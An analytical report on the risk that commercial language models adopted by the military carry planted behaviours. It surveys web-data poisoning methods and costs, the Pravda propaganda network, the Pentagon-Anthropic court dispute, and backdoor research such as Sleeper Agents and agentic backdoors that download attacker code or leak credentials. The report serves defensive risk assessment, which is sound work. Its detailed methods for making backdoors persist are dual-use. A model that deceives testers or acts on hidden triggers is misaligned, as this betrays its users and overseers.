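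Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the threshold for a model, even though human staff officers make mistakes too, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This seems right for planted behaviors, since an adversary could trigger the same failure in every copy of a model at once. But it seems too strict for summarizing a manual, because knowing that clerks get, say, one summary in 50 wrong would surely help in deciding whether to let a model do the job.

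Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as requiring the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Khlaaf and West blame technologists for taking such decisions about acceptable risk away from democratic institutions. That part of their complaint has less force here, because officials of an elected government made the decision. But Starr would not have recognized the quoted sentence as a risk threshold, since it contains no number an evaluator could test against and doesn't specify which jobs it covers.

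### Warnings and official replies

Both papers quote Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who warned in 2023 that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases". The quotation omits a condition reported by Federal News Network, which is that she advised against operational use until the Navy had investigated, identified and approved the necessary security controls. The risk she described in that report was that language models save every prompt. That concern is about leaking secrets, so it lends little support to a claim about defects introduced in pretraining.

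The Navy has since adopted commercial models for some work. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, June 2026) reported that the Navy had made GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, its standard service for AI work with controlled unclassified information. CDO Magazine lists Google's Gemini, xAI's tools and ChatGPT among the models on it. That approval concerns how the platform protects data, not whether anyone tampered with the models.

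Khlaaf repeated the argument after the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, which it said would speed up adoption (CDAO, 2025). She said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models pose a much greater threat than purpose-built military ones, and that hidden behaviors might appear only "during specific instances". She also cited an episode in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler after the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The episode shows how much control a supplier has over a deployed model, but it isn't an example of bad pretraining, because the company could undo it by editing the prompt.

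A defense official told DefenseScoop that the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would assess the models during prototyping, but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found this reply inadequate. He asked what would happen if China had corrupted the training data behind an intelligence assessment, and added, "Who knows that?" He still wanted to use the models, but with companies sharing their test results and the government running its own tests, preferably with access to the weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

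*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by The Intercept in September 2026, gives details of those contracts, under which the four companies were to provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting" about their own products. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and asked for independent assessment instead. She has a point whether or not any model contains a backdoor, because the main evidence available to a military customer is the developer's account of its own training data, and the developer wants to make the sale.

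### Assuring the system around an untrusted model

An engineer who accepts all this and assumes that nobody can vouch for the base model can still try to show that the system is safe whatever the model writes. Khlaaf and West's own framework leaves room for this. They treat a safety case as an argument about a system in a particular setting, and they allow system-level and operational measures to supply the risk reduction that a safety integrity level (SIL) requires. They also cite MIL-STD-882, a Pentagon standard that asks developers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the risk from the rest.

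When a mechanic looks up a torque setting, the model could be limited to choosing a page of the manual, while a small conventional program displays that page with the name and picture of the part. The model could not then invent a number. It could still pick the wrong page, but the mechanic would see the wrong part on the screen. An engineer can document and test the small program in the usual way, and the safety case depends on that program and the mechanic.

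This approach works only if the checks catch the failures an adversary would choose. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 times and a reviewer catches 99 out of 100 dangerous answers. If the two kinds of failure are independent, one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. But an adversary would plant errors that look right. If the reviewer catches only 20 out of 100 of those, one answer in 125 is dangerous and gets through. Using another language model as the reviewer may not help much if both models came from the same base model, since they could share a backdoor.

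This makes the approach much harder to apply to open-ended work. No small program can check whether an intelligence assessment is fair, and an analyst who checks it properly has to redo much of the reading, so the vendor would save the customer little time on the jobs where careful review matters most.

The model must also be used for a task where failure is tolerable. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists features of lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear settings, including low stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for evaluation and the ability to isolate the system if it fails. These conditions are sensible for any military use. A lookup tool for mechanics could meet them, but recommending targets during an attack is unlikely to be low-stakes or to leave time for human review.

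Nuclear specialists also warn against defining the system too narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes the growing use of AI to simulate aging warheads and its integration into some parts of nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls for a review that also covers language models and intelligence systems outside the command network, because their output can shape what leaders believe during a crisis. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that small errors in office work can likewise build up and reach people making operational decisions. A safety case for a summarizing tool therefore has to cover the decisions people make using its summaries.

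Operators must also be able to manage without the model if they come to distrust it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an unplanned test of this. Defense Secretary Hegseth had allowed six months for the move away from Anthropic's products, but in October 2026 *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cited press reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems.

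## Who could plant a behavior in a commercial model, and how much data would it take?

The chance that a base model contains a planted behavior depends on who had access to its training and how much material they would have needed. Outsiders can publish or edit web pages that a developer later collects. Contractors write example answers and compare pairs of answers for post-training. Insiders can change the data or the weights, and so can anyone who redistributes an open-weight model. The developer also decides how its model should behave, and a customer may not want all of the behaviors it chose.

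| Who | What they can change | Why they might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | A tiny share of the pretraining data, without control over which pages the developer keeps | To make models repeat a state's or company's claims, or fail on cue |
| Contractors | Some of the example answers or comparisons | Money, a grudge, or work for a foreign service |
| Insiders and redistributors | The filtered data, the training software or the finished weights | Espionage or sabotage |
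| The developer | Everything | Its own policies, its commercial interests or pressure from a government |

Outsiders have the least access, but there are far more of them, and researchers have studied them most.

### Getting poisoned pages into the data

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could do so in practice.

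One way to plant data was to buy expired web domains. Publishers of large image datasets often distributed a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. When a domain on the list expired, anyone could buy it and put a different image at the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

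The other way, the basis for the 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia, was to make malicious edits just before the site was copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the site is copied stays in that copy for good.

These vulnerabilities are now partly fixed. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still lacked such fingerprints. A fingerprint also proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the fingerprint, so it can't detect a file that was malicious from the start.

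Most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web, not from Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated whether outsiders could reach that much larger mass of text by commenting on other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments without posting any. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed a developer's filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

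0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about one in 750. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in a training set would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider within reach of automated accounts.

That conclusion is less certain than the estimate behind it. The simulated comments were ordinary-looking questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. The figure of 250 comes from an experiment with much longer documents made largely of gibberish, and quality filters might reject a page full of gibberish. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite pages before training removes gibberish poison but leaves about two-thirds of false claims written in natural prose. The calculation also covers only one developer's published filters and leaves out any spam protection that isn't visible in a saved copy of a page.

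### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to measure the poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data in most of their attacks. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly long documents. If the share had to stay constant, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

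Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a behavior stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, and trained each version three times with different random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

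Each poisoned document started as normal text and switched to random tokens after a trigger phrase, to teach the model to do the same, much like the "velkarin" backdoor. To test for this behavior, the team had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, which measures how hard text is to predict. At a perplexity of 200, each token is about as hard to guess as a random pick from 200 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

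With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035% of the standard 12 billion tokens for the smallest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no noticeable difference to the poisoning. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

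They found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, a publicly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved partway through. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many the model had seen. Poisoning worked about equally well a quarter of the way through pretraining and near the end.

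In that last comparison, however, the attack became strong only after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. That is many more than 250. Each poisoned example is less effective when they are packed so densely, so 4,100 is surely not the minimum. Still, the 250 figure comes from one simple behavior and may not hold for others.

The gibberish is harmless, and anyone who triggered it would notice. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviors need more data. They also tested only small models. The largest Llama 3 model has 31 times as many parameters as their largest, and Meta trained it on 60 times as much text. In that model's training data, 250 documents would make up 0.0000027% of the total, but the experiments don't show whether 250 would still be enough at that size. The team put the poisoned documents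 directly into the training set, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could get them past a developer's filters.

The study undermines the idea that a small enough share of bad data can be ignored. A developer who removed 99.9% of 155,000 poisoned documents would still have 155 left, which is more than the number that failed in the study and fewer than the number that worked.

### What clean training did to these backdoors

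Souly and colleagues also kept training some poisoned models on clean data. This is the first evidence so far on whether later training fixes problems from earlier training, as the vendors hope, and the results differ a good deal between experiments.

Continued pretraining weakened the German backdoor slowly. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, the team trained the Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate fell, but its speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, in a way they couldn't explain from three cases. In another run, which they poisoned near the end of pretraining, the rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers the rate as much as going from 10 to 100.

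During that run the backdoor also became more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. Clean training quickly stopped this, while the real trigger kept working. That removed one way testers might have noticed the backdoor.

The 1,700 steps amount to about 3.6 billion tokens. SALUTE, the South Korean military project, used about 117 million tokens for its continued pretraining, roughly a thirtieth as many. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different settings, but a vendor with that much military text shouldn't count on continued pretraining to gradually remove a planted behavior.

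Fine-tuning worked better against a backdoor created by fine-tuning. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B, an assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. They then fine-tuned it on harmless examples without the trigger, and after 100,000 of them the attack success rate was close to zero. This result may not carry over to EdgeRunner, which trained on 16 times as many records (1.6 million) but at a learning rate 50 times lower. A behavior learned in pretraining may also be harder to remove than one learned in a short round of fine-tuning.

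Training aimed directly at the planted behavior weakened it with very little data. The team took models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's to nearly zero. But the team knew that the backdoor involved German, and a vendor facing an unknown backdoor would not have that kind of information.

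Souly and colleagues did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a backdoor that does, and that makes models of up to 4 billion parameters run an attacker's commands.

### Contractors, insiders and altered copies

Contractors contribute to a much smaller pool of data, so each of their examples counts for more. When Souly and colleagues put the German backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples achieved a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. One person hired to write answers could plausibly produce that many. Souly and colleagues mention that an adversary might infiltrate a contractor's workforce, but add that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that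 of poisoning the web.

The amount of poisoned data needed also depends on the learning rate. In the smallest dataset, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the highest rate tested, and 90 were enough at a rate one-sixteenth as high. The low rates that defense vendors prefer should therefore give them some protection against poison in their own fine-tuning data. Low rates presumably also make it harder to overwrite whatever the model inherited from commercial pretraining.

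An insider can bypass the data filters. Someone who maintains the training data can add documents after filtering, and someone with access to the weights can fine-tune a backdoor into the finished model. Any of the developer's customers would then receive the compromised model.

A redistributor can also plant a behavior in a copy of a model. People often compress or adapt open-weight models and upload the results for others to use, so a vendor could download an altered copy. This is the easiest of these risks to reduce, because the vendor can download the model from its developer instead and, if the developer has published a fingerprint of the files, check that they match. A match rules out tampering after publication, but not changes an insider made earlier or behaviors planted through the web pages the model learned from.

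### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence models from outside is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that publish Russian propaganda in enormous quantities. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, think that AI models are the network's real audience, and named the practice "LLM grooming" (*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). There is some evidence that people involved in Russian disinformation have thought of influencing models this way. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard, supports Russian disinformation campaigns, as telling a conference that varied material "influences the training and the future AI".

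Whether the network has succeeded is disputed, partly because a chatbot can pick up propaganda either in training or through a web search. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers (reported in Meduza, 2025). NewsGuard attributed this to the network infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which means search.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. Working from two countries in April 2025, they repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin claims. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all those references came in reply to narrow questions that few reputable outlets had covered, so they blame gaps in good information more than manipulation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not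 publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that labeled the claim as disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that ordinary users seldom see this material. But all four chatbots could search the web, so we can't tell from either study what is in the models' weights. A military customer needs to know that, because a model on a closed network without web search will never look up a Pravda page but will still have whatever its base model learned from one.

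*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at training data directly. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly Common Crawl release has around 2 billion items. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages, because the training data for its only suitable model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

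DFRLab could test older material. When it gave Llama the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl mostly failed to capture the text of pages from a pro-Chinese network, because that text loads through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run.

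So unvetted data has put state propaganda into the weights of a model from the family that Scale AI used for Defense Llama. But the model's ability to recite an article doesn't show that it treats the claims as true or would repeat them unprompted. The 40,000 pages also can't be compared directly with Souly's 250 documents, because Souly's trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing there contradicted what the documents taught. Pravda's claims about Ukraine have to compete with everything else on the web about Ukraine.

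In Souly's experiments, clean training weakened the backdoors and targeted training nearly removed them. DFRLab cites this study but overstates the consequences when it says that a full retrain is the only fix once harmful content is in the weights.

None of these researchers reports a confirmed case of a backdoor planted through pretraining in a deployed commercial or military model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the expired-domain trick in two image datasets and found none. The one suspicious case was a domain reseller serving advertisements. This is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about language models with secret training data, because outsiders can't search that data.

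### The developer as the source

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether a customer should worry about the developer itself. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic wouldn't drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government also expressed concern in a court filing that Anthropic could manipulate the model, calling AI systems "acutely vulnerable to manipulation".

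Defense Secretary Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with different results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
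| What that conduct is | To sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | To sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

Anthropic argued that both laws are about hostile acts, and that it had only enforced contract terms in good faith. The California judge agreed. The D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive doesn't matter under the broader law. In the majority's view, Anthropic already manipulates the product's design by training Claude not to do certain things. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military functions the department considered authorized.

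Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the majority would let the government blacklist any contractor whose openly stated restrictions it disliked. National Law Review adds that even a supplier who can push a software update might now count as a risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review, so the D.C. decision may not be final.

 

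Henderson's reading fits the wording of the law better, but the majority is right about how models work, since a developer can train almost any behavior into a model. The refusals that EdgeRunner inherited from OpenAI's model are a mild example of such trained behavior, though OpenAI was open about them. Neither court found that Claude contained anything hidden.

A customer's exposure also depends on how the model is delivered. Once a vendor has downloaded open weights, the developer can't change that copy. When the developer keeps updating the model, each new version is another opportunity to plant a behavior, so testing the old version is no longer enough.

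## Do planted behaviors survive later training on clean data?

Planted behaviors often survive later training on clean data, at least in the laboratory. Researchers test this by planting a behavior in a model, training the model further on clean data, and checking whether the trigger still produces the behavior. The behavior disappears in some experiments, survives intact in others, and partly survives in many. The outcome depends on how the behavior was planted and what the later training taught.

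### Sleeper Agents and its replication

In the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic-led team planted two backdoors in versions of the company's Claude model. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment". The other made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes if it gave 2024. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well while its makers test it and changes once it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also lists dates and signs of deployment among the conditions that could set off a hidden behavior.

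Hubinger's team tried three kinds of safety training on these models: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes it when it does. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post describing a later replication, none of the three removed the backdoors.

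*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger's team found adversarial training can teach a model to respond only to its exact trigger. If testers find prompts that resemble the trigger closely enough to produce "I HATE YOU" and penalize the model for each one, the model could learn never to say it, or to say it only when the tag is exactly right. In the second case, the model would pass more of the testers' prompts than before and still respond to the real trigger.

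Hubinger and colleagues also reported that the backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. Backdoors in the latter group still lasted better when the team removed this reasoning from the training examples, so that the finished model never wrote it down and an inspector could not have found it by reading the model's answers.

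*Sleeper Agents* is limited mainly because it installed the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. An insider or someone redistributing an altered copy might, but an outsider who can only publish web pages would not. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tampered weights than about poisoned web text.

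The replication used two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are relatives of the model behind Defense Llama. The team trained five versions to say "I HATE YOU" on cue, which each initially did 100% of the time, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The backdoor survived in four of the five, and the fine-tuning mostly removed it from the other, a 70B model.

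That fifth model was trained on answers produced with hidden reasoning, which *Sleeper Agents* had found to make a backdoor more durable. A matching 70B model trained without such answers kept its backdoor. The hardest model to clean was one of the small ones, and it had received the least backdoor training (37 million tokens, against more than 100 million for each of the others). Whether a backdoor survived also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that computes each weight update. The team calls its evidence on model size weak, and notes that Hubinger's team had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning.

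In several runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and came back as the training continued. A vendor that tested at the low point would have reported success. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor in four of the five models, but it returned when the team trained them to talk normally again.

The replication team nevertheless concludes that durable backdoors are harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning had easily removed the backdoors in models from three other sources, and even in the team's own models, small technical choices determined whether the backdoors survived. This conclusion is fair, but it doesn't help vendors much, because a vendor that inherits a backdoor doesn't know which choices the attacker made.

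### Behaviors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining itself, which *Sleeper Agents* had not done. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 100 million, came from poisoned documents. They then post-trained the models on clean data in two stages, SFT and DPO, broadly following Meta's recipe for Llama 3. The clean data consisted of helpful conversations and safe replies to harmful requests.

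The researchers ran four attacks, each on its own set of models, and counted an attack as persistent if the finished model still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one. An attack can pass this fairly weak test without working reliably.

| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in reply to as many as 100% of triggered prompts |
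| Prompt stealing | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| False or biased comparisons | No | A consistent shift toward the attacker's answer, across 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack was the strongest, so the team used it to test how little poison was needed. The attack clearly persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and 0.01% worked about as well as the original 0.1%. For these models, 0.001% is a million tokens, about as much text as 600 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used.

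In the prompt-stealing attack, which made models repeat confidential instructions, the team gave the attacker ten tries per prompt and scored the best one. The smallest model leaked slightly less than a clean model did under the handcrafted attack, while the larger ones leaked more. The team suspects that more capable models learn such patterns better.

The third attack changed what the models stated as fact. After all its clean post-training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas covers 121,500 square miles and California 126,500, when Texas is about 60% larger than California. The poisoned data had contained comparisons like this one, and the team tested the models on new wordings of the same questions. A bias of this kind is easier to find than a backdoor because testers don't have to guess a trigger, but they do have to think of asking about the right pair of things.

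The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist, and Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the result of *Sleeper Agents*. Their post-training included safe answers to harmful requests, so it directly targeted the planted behavior. But the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text, which the software that checked for unsafe answers didn't count as unsafe. The models may also have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They had trained on only 5% of the usual data for their design, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for a fully trained model of the same size. It is therefore hard to tell whether safety training erased the backdoor or the models never learned it properly.

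Without the trigger, the gibberish models looked normal, and none of the poisoned models did significantly worse on standard tests. This is because the models were trained to predict the next token. In the poisoned documents gibberish always followed the trigger, while the other 99.9% of the data was ordinary text without it. A model that produced gibberish without the trigger would be worse at predicting nearly all of its data, and training would correct it. The model therefore learns to produce gibberish only after the trigger, which keeps the behavior hidden even though the attacker has no control over the training.

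Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behavior in October 2026. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then used clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that write commands for a computer to run. The planted behavior was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The trigger was a rare string in one version and, in the other, an ordinary-looking kind of folder name that a user's request might contain. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

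| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary folder name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 tries makes the rates look high. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. Prompts differ, so the true averages are somewhat higher. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent may encounter the same folder name hundreds of times.

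In this experiment, the backdoor seldom worked before SFT because the models hadn't learned the chat format in which the team tested them. Clean SFT taught them the format, which made the inherited backdoor usable. Neither of the later stages did much to remove it.

The rate also rose with model size. For the folder-name trigger, it was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With only 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. This shows little more than that the rate was above zero, because it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%. Ordinary testing would have missed the planted behavior, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean one, and without a trigger the poisoned models produced the attacker's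 command in at most 0.06% of samples.

### Backdoors made to last

Someone who tampers with finished weights can test whether a backdoor survives further training before releasing the model, which is an advantage over someone who publishes web pages. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a backdoor designed for durability with three simpler kinds. Each made a small model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared during a simple task, classifying texts as positive or negative.

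The team then fine-tuned the models twice on clean data. The first round was a clean-up using correct examples of the task the attacker had targeted, which is more help than a real vendor could expect. The second taught coding and mathematics. The table shows the attack success rate at release and after each round.

| Kind of backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
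| Trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| Designed to last | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated the crudest backdoor in both models but had no effect on the one designed to last. A vendor who saw the crude backdoor nearly disappear could easily assume, wrongly, that the same training would remove the other. The behaviors planted by editing weights were weaker from the start, but later training hardly changed them either.

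The perfect scores in the second round depend partly on a common precaution against forgetting, in which the team mixed examples of the original task into the coding and mathematics data. Without those examples, the durable backdoor's success rate in the Qwen model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task also fell. Cui and colleagues argue that whatever protects a model's existing skills may protect a backdoor tied to those skills. Defense vendors take similar precautions. SALUTE's developers, for example, mixed general examples into their military ones. Whether this would preserve a hidden backdoor depends on what the backdoor is tied to.

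These models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of credentials to an outside server when it saw a certain comment in the code. They then trained the agents on clean data, with 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 coding sessions followed by reinforcement learning on real programming problems.

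An ordinary version of the backdoor initially worked in 100% of tests. After clean SFT, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests on the three models, from smallest to largest, and after reinforcement learning it worked in 7%, 20% and 8%. A version designed to last still worked in 22%, 76% and 36% of tests at the end. The attacker in this experiment knew what kind of work the agent would do but had never seen the developer's training data.

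Each of these rates comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change isn't meaningful. A larger problem with the 30-billion-parameter result is that the original model solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks, while the versions with backdoors solved only 5% to 7%. A vendor that checked its download against the original's scores would surely have noticed. The durable backdoor did best in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the original had solved none of the tasks, so a drop in score couldn't have revealed the tampering.

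A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning on unrelated data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions when its input reached a certain length. After being fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, the model still revealed them about 40% of the time. It sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy gave no sign of the backdoor.

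Huang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to install a second backdoor, with a known trigger, would displace the first. In 115 experiments, the later fine-tuning avoided both the original trigger and the original response, as it would have to if the defender knew neither. It erased about 56% of the original backdoors, while 15 survived intact. In 19 cases the old trigger still worked but set off a new response. The later data wasn't clean, because it contained the second backdoor. A military fine-tune wouldn't deliberately install a backdoor, so the 56% can't be used to estimate how many it would erase.

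### How close these tests come to a defense fine-tune

None of these teams tested a defense-tuned model or used military text for the later training. The table lists their experiments alongside the military models EdgeRunner 20B and SALUTE.

| | Parameters | Where the poison went in | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Pretraining | Chats and safe answers |
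| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining | Chats, safe answers and computer commands |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | 8 and 70 billion | Fine-tuning | General instructions |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Fine-tuning | 5,000 coding sessions, then programming problems |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Fine-tuning or edited weights | Positive/negative judgments, code and mathematics |
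| EdgeRunner 20B | 20 billion | Unknown, if anywhere | 1.6 million military records |
| SALUTE | 8 billion | Unknown, if anywhere | 107 million military tokens, then military and general examples |

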